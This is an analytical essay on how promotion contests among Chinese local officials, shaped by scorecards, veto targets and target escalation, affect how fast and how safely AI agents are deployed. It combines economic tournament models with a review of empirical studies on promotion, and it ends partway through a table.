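# How Competition for Promotion Among Chinese Local Officials Affects the Speed and Safety of AI Deployment

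## How are Chinese local officials appointed, scored and promoted?

China's central government sets national goals for artificial intelligence (AI), but provincial, city and county officials largely decide how fast local hospitals, offices, factories and streets begin to use it. The Communist Party committee one level above appoints these officials, scores their work every year and promotes some of them. Spreading a new technology quickly may win a city leader points, publicity and investment that help with promotion, while waiting may let neighbouring cities get ahead. But a leader who hurries may have to answer for an accident. Whether competition for promotion speeds up AI deployment, and whether it makes deployment less safe, depends a good deal on how the party scores its officials and what powers it leaves them.

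Much of the deployment now under way concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks themselves by using software, files, accounts or machines. If a traveller asks about getting to Shanghai, a chatbot lists the trains, while an agent logs in to the booking account, buys the ticket and adds the journey to the calendar. Local governments already plan for widespread use of agents. The government of Chongqing, a city in the south-west, aims for more than 90% uptake of new AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2030 (重庆市人民政府, 2026).

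### Five levels of government, two leaders at each

*Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) counts 31 provincial-level units, 333 prefectures, 2,853 counties and 40,497 townships below the central government. A prefecture is usually a large city and its surroundings, including several counties.

Each level has two heads, a party secretary and a less senior head of government (a governor, mayor or county head). Under the party's regulations on local committees, published in full in 新华网's *中共中央印发《中国共产党地方委员会工作条例》* (2026), the secretary directs all of the committee's work and bears the main responsibility for it. The head of government is a deputy secretary and runs the administration. Both sit on a standing committee, which makes the important decisions between full meetings of the party committee and has 9 to 11 members in cities and counties and 11 to 13 in provinces.

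The party's Organization Department handles appointments, assessments, promotions and demotions, and local party committees have organization departments of their own. *Tournament-Style Political Competition and Local Protectionism* (Fang, Li and Wu, 2022) explains that appointments have worked "one level down" since 1984: the centre chooses provincial leaders, and each province chooses the leaders of its prefectures. Local party committees elect their secretaries, but the committee above must approve the result and can move or remove leaders between party congresses. A mayor therefore has to put the demands of superiors ahead of those of residents.

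China has almost nine counties to every prefecture, so most people who run a county cannot go on to run a prefecture. Researchers call this competition a promotion tournament, in which superiors compare officials of equal rank and promote the better performers. Fang and colleagues list loyalty, education, age, expertise and the local economy among the factors that count toward promotion.

How much the score itself counts is disputed. In Hulunbuir, a prefecture-level city in Inner Mongolia, nearly two-thirds of the officials who had gained a post or a grade since 2025 had an "excellent" rating from the previous two years, according to *内蒙古呼伦贝尔推进差异化考核 指标量体裁衣 结果刚性运用* (吴 and 曾, 2026). The city gives no matching figure for officials who gained neither, so this does not establish that the ratings led to the promotions.

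### How a scorecard works

A scorecard is the set of targets on which the level above evaluates a local leader each year. Ordinary targets earn a few points each, and priority targets carry more weight. Failing a veto target cancels the official's other achievements in that year's evaluation.

An older classification divides targets into "hard" and "soft". According to The Diplomat's *Changing Cadre Incentives* (2024), hard targets are binding and measurable and soft ones are neither, so leaders attend to the hard ones first. Growth in gross domestic product (GDP) has been the most important hard target, and in many places a veto target. Wang (2018), in *Reassessing the Performance Evaluation System in the Xi Jinping Era*, argues that this fixed ranking no longer describes the system. Targets vary by place and follow the year's political priorities. For example, a county in Hubei stressed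 poverty relief in 2016, and one in Zhejiang stressed tourism and services in 2017. The Hubei county also took 40% of each leading official's score directly from the result of the organisation they ran.

The scorecards have come to cover more over time. *Climate promotion tournaments and collaborative governance* (Zhou and Richardson-Barlow, 2026), which draws on interviews with 102 officials, traces the change from GDP to air and water quality and then to carbon. In April 2026 the central authorities issued a carbon assessment that comes close to a veto (reproduced in 新华社, *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《碳达峰碳中和综合评价考核办法》*, 2026). It sets control indicators, such as total emissions and coal consumption, and supporting indicators. A province that misses one control indicator or three supporting ones fails for the year, and the result feeds into decisions on appointments. However, the failure applies only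 to the carbon assessment and does not cancel a good year for growth on another scorecard.

Superiors generally compare localities with similar ones. 环球网's *江苏以高质量考核为高质量发展赋能增效* reports that Jiangsu sorts its 13 cities into three classes and gives innovation and openness more weight for Suzhou, which is in the first class. Gansu, a poorer western province, also sorts its 14 prefectures into three classes. 人民日报's *甘肃持续优化干部考核评价体系* (2026) reports that the province has cut the number of separate assessments it imposes on prefectures from 69 in 2024 to 11, and the number of second-level indicators from 2,556 to 451. Gansu's main development index has 57 indicators, including work safety and debt reduction, and some of the 57 can only lower a prefecture's score.

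In the city of Hulunbuir, points affect officials' bonus pay. The city adds points for official commendations and deducts them for seven kinds of serious negative event, for public criticism from higher authorities and for disciplinary penalties. Leadership teams rated "excellent" get a larger share of bonus pay, while those rated "average" get less and must explain themselves in writing. Such rules give leaders a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to conceal them.

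A province divides its targets among its prefectures, and each prefecture divides its own among counties and city departments. Many officials set their subordinates a higher target than the one they received, a practice called target escalation. For example, a province with a 5% growth target might ask its prefectures for 6%, and they might ask their counties for 7%. The extra margin protects officials if a subordinate falls short, and it makes them look keen. It also leaves the people at the bottom, who do the work, with the least slack.

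### A scorecard from Quanzhou

The data bureau of Quanzhou, a manufacturing city on the Fujian coast, runs the city's digital projects. In June 2025 it published its scorecard, which contains 58 indicators (泉州市数据管理局, 2025). The scorecard is for a department, so a mayor's would look different, but it lists every weight. Targets make up 60% of the final score, a public survey 30% and ratings by leaders 10%. The city then adds bonus points and subtracts penalties that its inspectors impose.

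| Component | Points within the targets | Share of final score |
|---|---|---|
| Functional tasks (networks, applications, investment, data) | 70 | 42% |
| Administrative capacity | 20 | 12% |
| Civic conduct | 4 | 2.4% |
| Public order | 4 | 2.4% |
| Work safety | 1 | 0.6% |
| Fire safety | 1 | 0.6% |
| Ratings by leaders | – | 10% |
| Public survey | – | 30% |

Most of the functional tasks require the bureau to reach a set number by a deadline. The bureau earns two points for a package that includes at least 30 new applications of 5G and AI, two for building 3,000 5G base stations, and two for signing and starting at least one digital project worth 500 million yuan or more. It earns three points for producing one innovation suitable for others to copy, which is more than work safety and fire safety are worth combined.

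The security tasks are worth two points. To earn them, the bureau must inspect the city's government data platform at least once, stage at least one simulated attack on it, and get it through two security assessments. The attack drill is a sensible requirement, but these tasks cover only that platform. The bureau's target for the 30 new applications depends only on their number, and no task requires it to check whether they work safely once they are running.

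The single point for work safety is weak evidence of how much safety counts. A data bureau has few dangerous workplaces, and although this scorecard contains no veto, a veto in another document could matter more than any of the scorecard's weights.

It does show higher levels of government passing targets down to the bureau. Five points depend on the bureau's part in the province's assessment of Quanzhou, which includes grades for digital development and the digital economy. Each functional task is listed with the city or provincial document it came from, the section head and deputy director responsible for it, and the month it is due. The instructions tell staff to meet the targets in full or exceed them, and not to falsify the figures.

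### What local leaders control

Local leaders hold most of the tools for getting a technology into use. They allocate urban land, issue many of the permits needed for businesses and road tests, and decide what the city's hospitals and offices buy. They can also pay firms directly. Zhejiang's draft economic policy for 2025, *关于推动经济高质量发展的若干政策（2025年版）（征求意见稿）* (浙江政务服务网), encourages localities to issue vouchers that cut the cost of computing power for companies, and promises some provincial money towards them. Many cities also have state investment funds, and Chongqing has written its own rules for such funds (重庆市人民政府, 2026).

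That overlap matters for safety because the local bureaus that inspect workplaces, roads and markets depend on the local government for budgets and staff, though they take technical guidance from national ministries. An inspector who slows a project down may therefore be delaying a local leader's best result of the year.

Local leaders do not control national law, tax rates or their own appointments. Their policy documents cannot override those of higher levels of government, and the central government can veto a local policy. In AI, for example, developers must file their public-facing large models with the national cyberspace regulator. Nanjing cannot waive this requirement, though it has set up an office to promote its AI software industry and advertises that 41 models from the city have passed the filing, 62% of the total for Jiangsu province.

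Most central directives, however, let local governments decide whether and when to take part, according to Luo and colleagues' study of millions of policy documents and government work reports. Between 2004 and 2020, 82% of the policies in prefectures' portfolios had begun as local initiatives. After 2013, the share of policies that came from the central government rose by 40%, and promotions went to officials who carried out central policy most actively rather than, as before, to those who tried something new. The data end in 2020, before the current AI drive. If the pattern still holds, a local leader gains more by being early to adopt a technology that Beijing has endorsed than by inventing a local one or holding back.

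### Why short terms matter

A party committee's term is five years, and under the regulations new leaders are expected to serve all of it. But the level above may move or replace standing committee members mid-term, normally up to half of them. *Controlling the Cadres*, a study of personnel management under Xi Jinping, notes that officials who spend a long time at the grassroots may be too old to compete for higher ranks by the time they could reach them.

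 In other words, an official who starts low has few years in which to be noticed.

The benefits of a new technology can also appear before its problems. A mayor who subsidises AI agents can show installations, press coverage and new firms within months. A badly built system may leak data or need expensive repairs only after that mayor has moved on, leaving the successor to deal with it. Fang and colleagues found a related effect in government purchasing, where the bias against firms from rival cities was stronger near the end of leaders' terms.

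In February 2026 the party launched the governance-performance campaign, an education and discipline drive against vanity projects and falsified achievements. Xinhua's *CPC launches education campaign to promote sound performance mindset* (2026) describes it as aimed mainly at chief officials from county level up. South China Morning Post's *Why is the Communist Party of China warning cadres about their performance?* (2026) reported that the faults under discussion included pursuing electric vehicles and AI without regard to local conditions.

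The revised regulations on local committees go further. 上游新闻's *时隔11年再修订，中央印发重要条例，有多个新增内容* (2026) lists the additions, which include a ban on pursuing development without safety. If a standing committee breaks the rules and causes a major error, the secretary and the members who took part in the decision are now accountable for life, though members who clearly objected at the time may escape blame. This rule is aimed at officials who leave before the consequences of their decisions appear, but it took effect only on 7 November 2026, so it has little track record.

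### Promotion, revenue and jobs

Promotion is one of at least three reasons for local leaders to want fast growth. Local governments keep part of the tax that firms pay, and they need the money for schools, salaries and debts. They also want jobs for residents, since unemployment brings hardship and sometimes unrest. A mayor with no hope of promotion still has the other two reasons to attract an AI company.

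The motives are hard to tell apart because the same results serve all of them. In February 2025 the acting head of Gangcha, a small county in Qinghai province, reported to the local congress on the previous year. 刚察县人民政府's *政府工作报告* (2025) records that output rose 7.9%, budget revenue 4.3% and household income per person 5.8%. It also records that industrial output grew 56.5 percentage points faster than the prefecture's average, and investment 34.4 points faster. The revenue pays the county's bills however its neighbours perform, and only the comparison with the prefecture is directly relevant to a contest for promotion.

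Fang and colleagues found that cities gave fewer contracts to firms from another city when the two mayors had similar chances of promotion, and so were closer rivals. Rivalry between the mayors explains this pattern, but revenue alone does not, because a mayor who cares only about revenue should favour local firms over all outside firms, whichever city they come from.

Concern about jobs may even lead local leaders to slow the deployment of AI agents. A company that builds agents brings jobs to the city, but agents that process forms or answer customers may take jobs from people who already live there. A leader who wants promotion can count both the company and the use of agents as progress in AI, while a leader worried about employment has reason to welcome the company but go slowly on using agents.

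## What does a promotion contest do to speed and care, in theory?

Economists' standard model of competition for promotion helps show when such a contest would speed up AI deployment and when it would make officials careless about safety. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, used the model to explain, among other things, why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day they become president. Zhou Li-An (2007), in *中国地方官员的晋升锦标赛模式研究*, applied it to China's local leaders and argued that the hope of promotion is a more basic and lasting motive for them than tax revenue.

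### Two mayors and one prize

Suppose two mayors compete for one higher post. Each mayor's result is effort plus luck, where luck is whatever the mayor cannot control, such as a large employer closing. The province promotes the mayor with the better result, however small the margin. Promotion is worth W more to a mayor than staying put. Effort e uses up C(e) of the mayor's time, money and political favours.

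If the rival's effort is r, the mayor wins whenever e − r is larger than the rival's luck minus the mayor's own. Let G(x) be the probability that this difference in luck is below x, and g(x) its density, which is the rate at which G rises at x. The mayor then chooses e to maximise

W × G(e − r) − C(e).

A little more effort raises the chance of winning at the rate g(e − r), so the mayor keeps adding effort until W × g(e − r) equals the marginal cost, C′(e). The rival faces the same problem. If the two are alike they choose the same effort, the gap e − r is zero, and the condition becomes

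W × g(0) = C′(e).

Each mayor works harder until the burden of a little more effort equals the prize multiplied by the resulting increase in the chance of winning. That increase is large when a near tie is likely, because a little more effort can then decide the contest.

For example, suppose the prize is worth 10 and effort costs e²/2, so marginal cost is e. If each mayor's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then g(0) is 1/(2σ√π), or about 0.28/σ. Each mayor chooses an effort of 1.4 when σ = 2 and 0.7 when σ = 4. Doubling the prize doubles the effort. Each mayor still has an even chance of promotion, because the rival has sped up too, but a mayor who slowed down alone would be less likely to win promotion.

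Rivals try less hard when they are unequal. If one mayor starts 4 points ahead in the σ = 2 example, both cut their effort from 1.4 to 0.5, since extra work is unlikely to change the outcome. Zhou makes the same point about China, where local officials have little reason to try if their province ranks rich and poor places together. This is a reason for provinces to sort their cities into classes, as Jiangsu and Gansu do.

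Lazear and Rosen's contestants choose how hard to work but not how much risk to take. A mayor can often choose both, and one who is behind has reason to gamble. The mayor who starts 4 points behind has about an 8% chance of winning. Switching to an untried project that doubles the spread of the mayor's own luck, without improving the average result, raises that chance to about 19%. Zhou expects the age limits on Chinese officials to encourage such gambles, because someone who misses one round may never get another.

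### Rollout and safety compete for the same effort

So far each mayor has had only one task. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In one example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

A mayor deploying AI agents can put effort into rollout, e, or into safety, s. Rollout means signing up offices, hospitals and firms, while safety means testing the agents, limiting what they can do and training the people who supervise them. The cost to the mayor is

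(e² + s²)/2 + k·e·s,

where k lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far one kind of work gets in the way of the other. If the same ten engineers must do both jobs, k is high. Cao, Weng and colleagues, in *Minimum Performance Targets, Multitasking, and Incentives*, use the same form of cost in a model of Chinese officials who must deliver both growth and clean air.

The mayor's score is e + m·s, where m is how well safety shows up in the score. Each extra point of score is worth B to the mayor, and in the two-mayor contest B is W × g(0). The mayor adds rollout effort until its marginal reward equals its marginal cost, and does the same for safety:

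B = e + k·s  
B·m = s + k·e

Substituting e = B − k·s into the second line gives

s = B(m − k)/(1 − k²) if m is greater than k, and s = 0 otherwise.

A mayor who is already busy with rollout puts no effort into safety unless m exceeds k, because the first hour of safety work loses k·B through disrupted rollout and adds m·B to the mayor's score. The table shows the results for k = 0.5.

| How well safety shows up in the score (m) | Safety effort (s) | Rollout effort (e) |
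|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | B |
| 0.5 | 0 | B |
| 0.75 | 0.33B | 0.83B |
| 1 | 0.67B | 0.67B |

Adding safety to the scorecard may therefore achieve nothing. If a province raised m from 0 to 0.5, mayors would behave the same way, though the published scorecard would look much more balanced. m also depends on whether safety problems come to light while the mayor is still in office, not only on the printed weight. If safety carries full weight but inspectors notice only half of the lapses, or half of the failures appear after the mayor has moved on, m is nearer 0.5 than 1. The table also shows that greater safety slows deployment, with rollout falling by a third from the first row to the last.

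In this example a bigger prize does not reduce safety effort, which is either zero already or rises along with rollout. But if the mayor has some other reason to value safety, such as concern for residents, the stiffer competition that comes with a bigger prize can drive out safety effort. Suppose that reason is worth 1 for each unit of safety effort, and m is 0. When B is 0.5, the mayor puts in 1 unit of safety effort and no rollout effort. When B is 1, both efforts are 0.67. When B reaches 2, safety effort is zero and rollout effort is 2.

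Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that when the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract may be a flat wage with no reward for results. A homeowner who cannot judge a builder's workmanship, for instance, may be wise not to pay a bonus for finishing early. Zhou doubts that this would work for Chinese local government. Officials there have wide powers and few local checks, so without a strong reward for growth they might become idle or corrupt. He regards the growth contest as the lesser evil, at least until the public has some say in how the party assesses officials.

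Safety work can also help rollout, in which case k is negative and a reward for rollout encourages safety as well. Chen and Xu (2011), in *走向“为和谐而竞争”*, build a similar link into a contest between two local governments that compete on growth alone. In their model, public services such as education make growth policies more effective, so officials provide some even though these services aren't scored, but only if the incentive is strong enough. On the model's scale, an incentive of 0.8 produces growth effort of 0.8 and no effort on services, while an incentive of 1.5 produces growth effort of 2 and service effort of 1.

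AI agents could fit either case. Testing an agent before launch delays the launch, which makes k positive. But users may abandon an agent that keeps making mistakes, which would lower the adoption figures. This would affect a mayor's chances of promotion only if the mistakes came to light before the next promotion decision.

### What a veto target adds

A veto target can raise safety effort and slow the rollout. With k = 0.5, m = 0 and B = 1, the same mayor facing no veto chooses rollout effort of 1 and safety effort of 0, for a net gain of 0.5 after costs. If the province cancels the whole reward when safety effort falls below 0.4, the mayor does the required 0.4 and cuts rollout effort to 0.8. The net gain falls to 0.24, which is still better than giving up.

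The veto leads the mayor to put effort into safety, which the score alone did not do. But the mayor has no reason to go beyond 0.4, even if a little more effort would prevent many accidents. And if the province set the minimum above 0.67, the burden of meeting it would outweigh the reward, and the mayor would do better to drop out of the contest.

Cao and colleagues add punishment to the contest. In their model, an official who misses a clean-air target has no chance of promotion, and the further the city falls short, the more likely the official is to be punished. Suppose a city needs 250 days of good air in a year. Once it has them, perhaps in November, keeping polluting factories closed does nothing more for the mayor's evaluation. A city that has already had 116 bad days cannot reach 250, but its mayor still has reason to act, because missing by 5 days carries a lower risk of punishment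 than missing by 40. The model therefore predicts that officials reduce their effort if they meet the target early but keep working even when they are certain to miss it. Cao and colleagues found both patterns in Chinese air-quality data for 2015 to 2019.

### Why a veto rewards hiding accidents

Higher officials can act only on the accidents they learn about, so a mayor can avoid a veto by preventing accidents or by concealing them. Suppose promotion is worth 10 to the mayor, and there is a 30% chance of a serious accident that would rule it out that year if reported. The expected loss is 3. Inspections reduce the chance of an accident to 10%, but the mayor loses 1.5 by running them, for a total expected loss of 2.5. The mayor loses only 0.5 by pressing hospitals and companies to keep quiet. If this hides two accidents in three, the chance of a reported accident also falls to 10%, and the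 total is 1.5. The mayor therefore does better by hiding accidents, although residents suffer three times as many as they would with inspections.

Better detection makes concealment less attractive. If half of hidden accidents are later discovered and the mayor loses the promotion anyway, the total loss from concealment is also 2.5, the same as from inspection. With an extra penalty for lying, a lower detection rate would be enough to make prevention the better choice. A harsher penalty for the accident itself would not have the same effect, because it increases the benefit of hiding accidents as well as the benefit of preventing them. The temptation to conceal is greatest just after an accident, when it is too late for prevention and the whole year's reward depends on the report.

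Chen and Xu report, for example, that where residents' petitions to higher authorities count as a veto, local officials have intercepted petitioners to make their own records look clean. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found signs of manipulation in provinces' reports of accidental deaths, which were subject to official ceilings.

### Why targets escalate

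Target escalation may have a cause besides caution and the wish to look keen. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) argue in *Target Setting in Tournaments* that a higher target intensifies competition among lower-level officials. In one simple version of their model, an official's points depend on how far growth exceeds the target, and the chance of promotion is the official's share of all the points. Suppose two cities grow by 8% and 7%, and each gets one point plus one more for every percentage point above target. With a target of 5%, they have 4 points and 3, so the faster city's mayor has a 57% chance of promotion. With a target of 7%, they have 2 points and 1, and the chance rises to 67%. The same lead in growth now gives a larger advantage, so both mayors try harder.

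A superior cannot raise the target indefinitely, because officials who expect too little in return for their effort will stop competing. The better their chance of winning, the higher the target they will accept. If one leader is promoted from each group, a provincial leader competing with 30 others has about a 3% chance, while a prefecture's leader competing with 9 others has a 10% chance and will accept a higher target for a prize of the same value. China's groups of rivals generally get smaller further down the hierarchy, so in the model, targets are higher at lower levels.

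Official growth targets did rise at each level down from the central government. Zhou reports that the central government set a target of 7.5% a year for the five-year plan that began in 2006, while the provinces' targets averaged 10.1%. Li and colleagues found that cities' annual targets between 2004 and 2015 were generally 2 to 3 percentage points above those of their provinces, though provinces exceeded the central target less often after Xi Jinping played down GDP growth in 2014. Provinces with more economically important cities also set lower targets, as the model predicts, but this relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance when Li and colleagues counted all cities equally. They found no evidence that officials used high targets to win more money from above or to signal loyalty. This gives their explanation some support, but officials may still have set higher targets to leave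 a safety margin.

*Target and Performance* (Liu and Li, 2024) found that completion rates for air-quality targets from 2016 to 2020 first rose and then fell as the targets became more demanding, much as we would expect if officials give up when targets get too hard.

Escalation may also push officials to favor speed over care. Suppose the central government wants 100 AI applications from each area and every level adds 20%. The province asks for 120, the prefecture for 144 and the county for 173, which is 73% more than the central government wanted. No level can raise a target of zero serious accidents in the same way. The county may also have the same few people to check the extra applications.

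### When rivals copy one another, and when they refuse

Anything that affects all contestants equally leaves their ranking unchanged. Green and Stokey (1983) showed in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* that this makes a contest better than separate contracts when shared shocks are large, and worse when there are none. For example, nobody knows in advance how quickly offices can adopt AI agents, so provincial leaders may learn more about their mayors by comparing them than by setting each a fixed target.

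The same property gives a mayor who is ahead a reason to copy the one behind. Suppose one city leads another by 1 point, and the trailing city adopts a new AI system that has a 60% chance of adding 3 points and a 40% chance of subtracting 3. If the leading city does nothing, it loses its place whenever the system succeeds. If it adopts the same system and gets the same result, it stays 1 point ahead whether the system succeeds or fails. The trailing mayor would therefore rather try something the leader will not copy.

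Copying can therefore protect a mayor's career without making the technology safer. If every city buys the same faulty system, all of them suffer and none falls in the ranking. Some mayors also copy because they hope to repeat a neighbour's success. Zhou describes county and township officials in Henan who visited the prosperous coastal provinces of Jiangsu and Zhejiang in the 1990s. They then forced villages at home to set up their own enterprises, but most of these failed.

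Mayors have reason to refuse cooperation that would help a rival more than themselves. In the model of Fang and colleagues, a mayor chooses projects from the home city and from a rival city, and cares about both promotion and the projects' long-term quality. A mayor who cared only about quality would take half from each city. But every project from the rival city also improves the rival's results, so the mayor takes fewer than half from there. This bias disappears if the projects do not help the rival city or if promotion has no value. It shrinks if the mayors belong to the same political faction, because each then gains something from the other's success.

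In the earlier contest, with a prize of 10 and σ = 2, a half-point gain for the rival lowers a mayor's expected winnings by about 0.7. If a firm in the rival city sells a safer AI agent and the contract would give that city half a point, the mayor will buy the local product unless they value the extra safety at more than 0.7. For the same reason, mayors have an incentive not to warn neighbouring cities about a fault.

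Rivals sometimes cooperate. Xu, Li and Wang (2007), in *区域一体化、经济增长与政治晋升*, model officials who all want promotion but may either close their markets to one another or join them, depending on conditions. For example, two cities that share the results of road tests might each gain 2 points, which would improve their positions against a third city without changing the gap between them.

### Assumptions that could fail

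All these results depend on officials believing that a higher score improves their chances of promotion. If superiors promote their friends or sell posts, an extra point is worth less, B falls, and the contest has less effect on both speed and care. Mei and Zhai (2018), in *“政绩出官”可持续吗?*, found a fairly significant link between mayors' economic results and their promotion over the whole period from 1982 to 2011. When they split the period into three decades, the link was significant only in the middle one. Even if the link is weak, mayors would still face some pressure to roll out AI quickly, because they also want revenue and jobs.

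Officials may also fear blame more than they want promotion. Zhou names officials who only want to keep their posts as one of the two main threats to a promotion contest. Fear of blame for an accident works like the mayor's private reason for care in the earlier example, where a weak contest led to safety effort and no rollout. Useful systems could then arrive late. But officials can also be blamed for falling behind on a national priority, and that fear speeds up deployment too. An official who fears blame also has as much reason to hide an accident as one who wants promotion.

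Finally, the harm may fall outside the jurisdiction. Suppose a city buys an AI agent that leaks the records of people across the country, nine-tenths of whom live elsewhere. Even if the city's score reflected every injury to its own residents, it would capture only a tenth of the harm, so m would be 0.1. With k at 0.5, the mayor would put no effort into preventing the leak. Better local inspection would not solve this, because the rest of the harm would be recorded in other cities. The province could count the harm in its other cities, but only the central government could count all of it.

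## Does good performance really win promotion?

The mayors in the model hurry because a better result improves their chance of promotion. For two decades researchers have tested that link on the careers of real officials, usually measuring performance by GDP growth. They disagree about provincial leaders and even more about prefecture leaders. The evidence is better for the change in rewards that Luo and colleagues date to 2013.

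### Provincial leaders: growth or connections?

Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, followed the top leaders of China's provinces from 1979 to 1995. Leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to win promotion and less likely to lose office. Average growth over a leader's time in office mattered more than growth in any one year. Superiors trying to judge ability would weigh growth this way, because one good year may be luck. A rushed project that improves a single year's figures therefore helps a leader less than steady growth does.

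*Officials Promotion Tournament in China Theory and Evidence* (2015) reports that Tao and colleagues re-estimated the relationship between growth and promotion in 2010, using data for 1980–1995 and 1979–2002, and found no promotion tournament. They also objected that official growth figures are padded and that the party posts some leaders to the provinces to give them experience. If the party sends someone it has already picked for high office to a booming coastal province for a few years, growth and promotion would be correlated even though the growth did not earn the promotion.

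Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, studied how members of the Central Committee, a body of a few hundred senior officials, ranked within the party, rather than what post they held next. They found no evidence that strong growth brought a higher rank at any party congress of the reform era. Ties to top leaders, education and the revenue a province collected all played substantial roles. Collecting revenue is also a kind of performance, so these results do not mean that promotion depended only on connections. They suggest that the party rewarded what its leaders needed at the time rather than growth.

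Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim argued in 2015 that performance and connections work together in winning promotion. Their data, which *Promotion through Connections* (2017) describes and reuses, cover 187 provincial party secretaries and governors who held 258 posts between 1993 and 2009. A leader had a 7% chance of promotion in a given year and a 26% chance over a whole spell in office. Jia and colleagues counted a leader as connected if the leader and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven to nine people who run the party, had once worked in the same branch of the party or government at the same time.

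A one-standard-deviation rise in growth increased the yearly chance of promotion by 5.3 percentage points more for connected leaders than for unconnected ones. Leaders with weak growth were unlikely to be promoted, with or without connections. Jia and colleagues suggest that top leaders want able colleagues but fear able rivals, so they promote able people they trust. The pattern was stronger when the provincial leader was much younger than the patron, which fits this explanation because a much younger official is less of a threat.

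A 26% chance over 258 posts comes to only about 67 promotions. With so few, a slightly different definition of "promotion" or "connection" may change the result. Su and Tao, in *Meritocracy or Patronage*, studied provincial officials over a longer period, from 1978 to 2020, and found that work ties with central leaders helped their careers while economic performance did not. Landry, Lü and Duan, who compared several levels of government, found that neither growth nor connections predicted the promotion of provincial party secretaries. Growth may therefore help a provincial leader who has a patron, but the evidence that it helps one without a patron is weak.

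### Prefectures and counties

National leaders have less to fear from an able county head than from an able governor, so they can reward results more freely at lower levels. *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* (2016), summarising earlier work by Landry and colleagues, reports that the evidence that economic growth affects officials' careers is more robust at those levels. However, the effect is not always a promotion.

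In his 2020 thesis, *Essays in Chinese political economy*, the economist Michael Wiebe found no relationship between economic growth and promotion among prefecture leaders. The result held for different definitions of promotion, statistical models and measures of growth. He also checked whether superiors rewarded growth only among connected leaders, as they seemed to in the provinces, or only among leaders with good environmental records, and found neither pattern.

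Wiebe's *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021) re-analysed five papers that had reported a link between performance and promotion. He attributes their results to data errors or to specific choices of method, and finds that the results do not hold under reasonable alternatives. He did find some evidence that leaders of faster-growing counties were more likely to be promoted, but he regards this as a correlation, not as strong evidence that competition among counties caused China's growth.

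Other studies still find a link for prefectures. Luo and colleagues find that growth and promotion were positively related throughout 2004 to 2020, though notably less so in recent years. Yi, in *Political Structure and Balance of Power*, collected the careers of 536 prefecture party secretaries and 583 mayors, and found that secretaries with faster growth had better prospects. Mei and Zhai found a significant link for mayors in only one of three decades, so the answer may depend on the period. These results conflict with Wiebe's, and nobody has shown exactly which differences in data or definitions explain why. It would be unwise to base an argument about AI on the claim that prefecture leaders win promotion by raising GDP.

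Superiors may also reward reported results rather than real ones. Yi found that party secretaries tended to fabricate growth before their last chance of promotion. *The Limits of Meritocracy* (Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang, 2016) compared two measures of how well mayors enforced the one-child policy. Mayors' self-reported results predicted their promotion, but a measure they could not manipulate did not. The pattern fits a government that wants to reward merit but underestimates how hard performance is to verify. Local governments can also self-report how many AI applications they have put into use, so superiors who reward that number without checking it may be rewarding reported rather than actual deployment.

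### Tracing 115,679 policies

Luo and colleagues studied promotion by looking at what officials did in office. They collected 3.7 million policy documents and government work reports. A prefecture's annual work report opens with a review of the policies it carried out the previous year, and they extracted policy names from these reviews for 2004 to 2020. They kept specific schemes and discarded slogans such as "promoting environmental protection". Research assistants checked each name, and then ChatGPT-4o checked it again. Luo and colleagues then searched for every name in documents going back to 1980 to see which government had used it first and which had followed.

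This gave them 115,679 policies, of which 94,685 (82%) had begun locally. About a quarter of the local policies later became national policies or central trials, while almost a third never spread beyond the place that invented them. For example, Zhejiang introduced a system for disposing of household waste in 2006. Several other provinces and cities adopted it over the next three years, the central government did so in 2010, and more than 130 prefectures have adopted it since.

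The 82% figure counts each policy once, so a policy that only one city tried counts as much as a national one. Central policies spread more widely, so they make up a larger share of a prefecture's policies than of that count. In a typical year, 63% of a prefecture's policies originated below the central government and had no central endorsement.

Luo and colleagues found that differences between city leaders explained five times as much of the variation in policy innovation as differences between cities. They could separate the two because the party moves leaders from city to city. When the leader who had started a policy left the post, the policy's spread to other prefectures slowed by 41.6% and did not recover. The slowdown was greater if the leader had left without a promotion. Leaders apparently promote their own policies for as long as they can take credit for them. A city's AI scheme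 may also lose its main backer when a leader leaves, although the study measured how policies spread to other cities, not whether the original city maintained them.

### Rivals avoid each other's inventions

Prefectures with similar incomes tend to have similar policies, as we would expect if they learn from places like themselves. But Luo and colleagues found that two prefectures' policies were less similar when their leaders were close rivals. They judged rivalry by how alike the leaders were in starting age, rank, education, previous experience and a few other traits, reasoning that similar officials compete for similar posts. One of their examples is Beijing's refusal to copy Shanghai's widely praised auctions of car licence plates.

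Two rival leaders may simply govern places that need different things. To account for this, Luo and colleagues followed the same pair of prefectures over time, since a change of leader can make the pair closer rivals while much else about the two places stays the same. They also looked only at leader changes in the city that might copy, while the inventing city's leader stayed the same. The pattern held in both tests, which makes it more convincing than a simple comparison between cities.

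A one-standard-deviation increase in rivalry reduced the chance of copying by only 1.2%. The effect may be larger within a province, because Luo and colleagues compared prefectures across the whole country. Mayors in different provinces usually answer to different superiors and seldom compete for the same post.

Rivalry also did much less to deter cities from copying each other after 2013. A mayor who carries out a central policy gives no credit to the mayor next door, even if the neighbour did it first. The State Council, China's cabinet, endorsed the spread of AI in its AI Plus programme in August 2025. If the pattern still holds, rivalry will do little to stop one city from copying another's AI scheme, whether or not the scheme is sound.

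### From inventing policies to carrying them out

Luo and colleagues gave each prefecture leader two scores to find out what superiors rewarded. The innovation score covers policies that began locally. It divides the number of prefectures that eventually adopted each policy by the leader's place in the order of adoption, then averages the results across all such policies. If 100 prefectures adopt a policy, the first leader to adopt it gets 100 for it, the second 50 and the tenth 10. The compliance score applies the same formula to policies that began with the central government. A leader therefore scores well on compliance by adopting early the central policies that became widespread, whether or not those policies worked.

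They then compared leaders who had been promoted by the end of their terms with those who had not. The table shows the results alongside other changes in how prefectures made policy.

| Measure | Before 2013 | After 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefectures adopting a typical new central policy within three years | About 10 | Nearly 30 |
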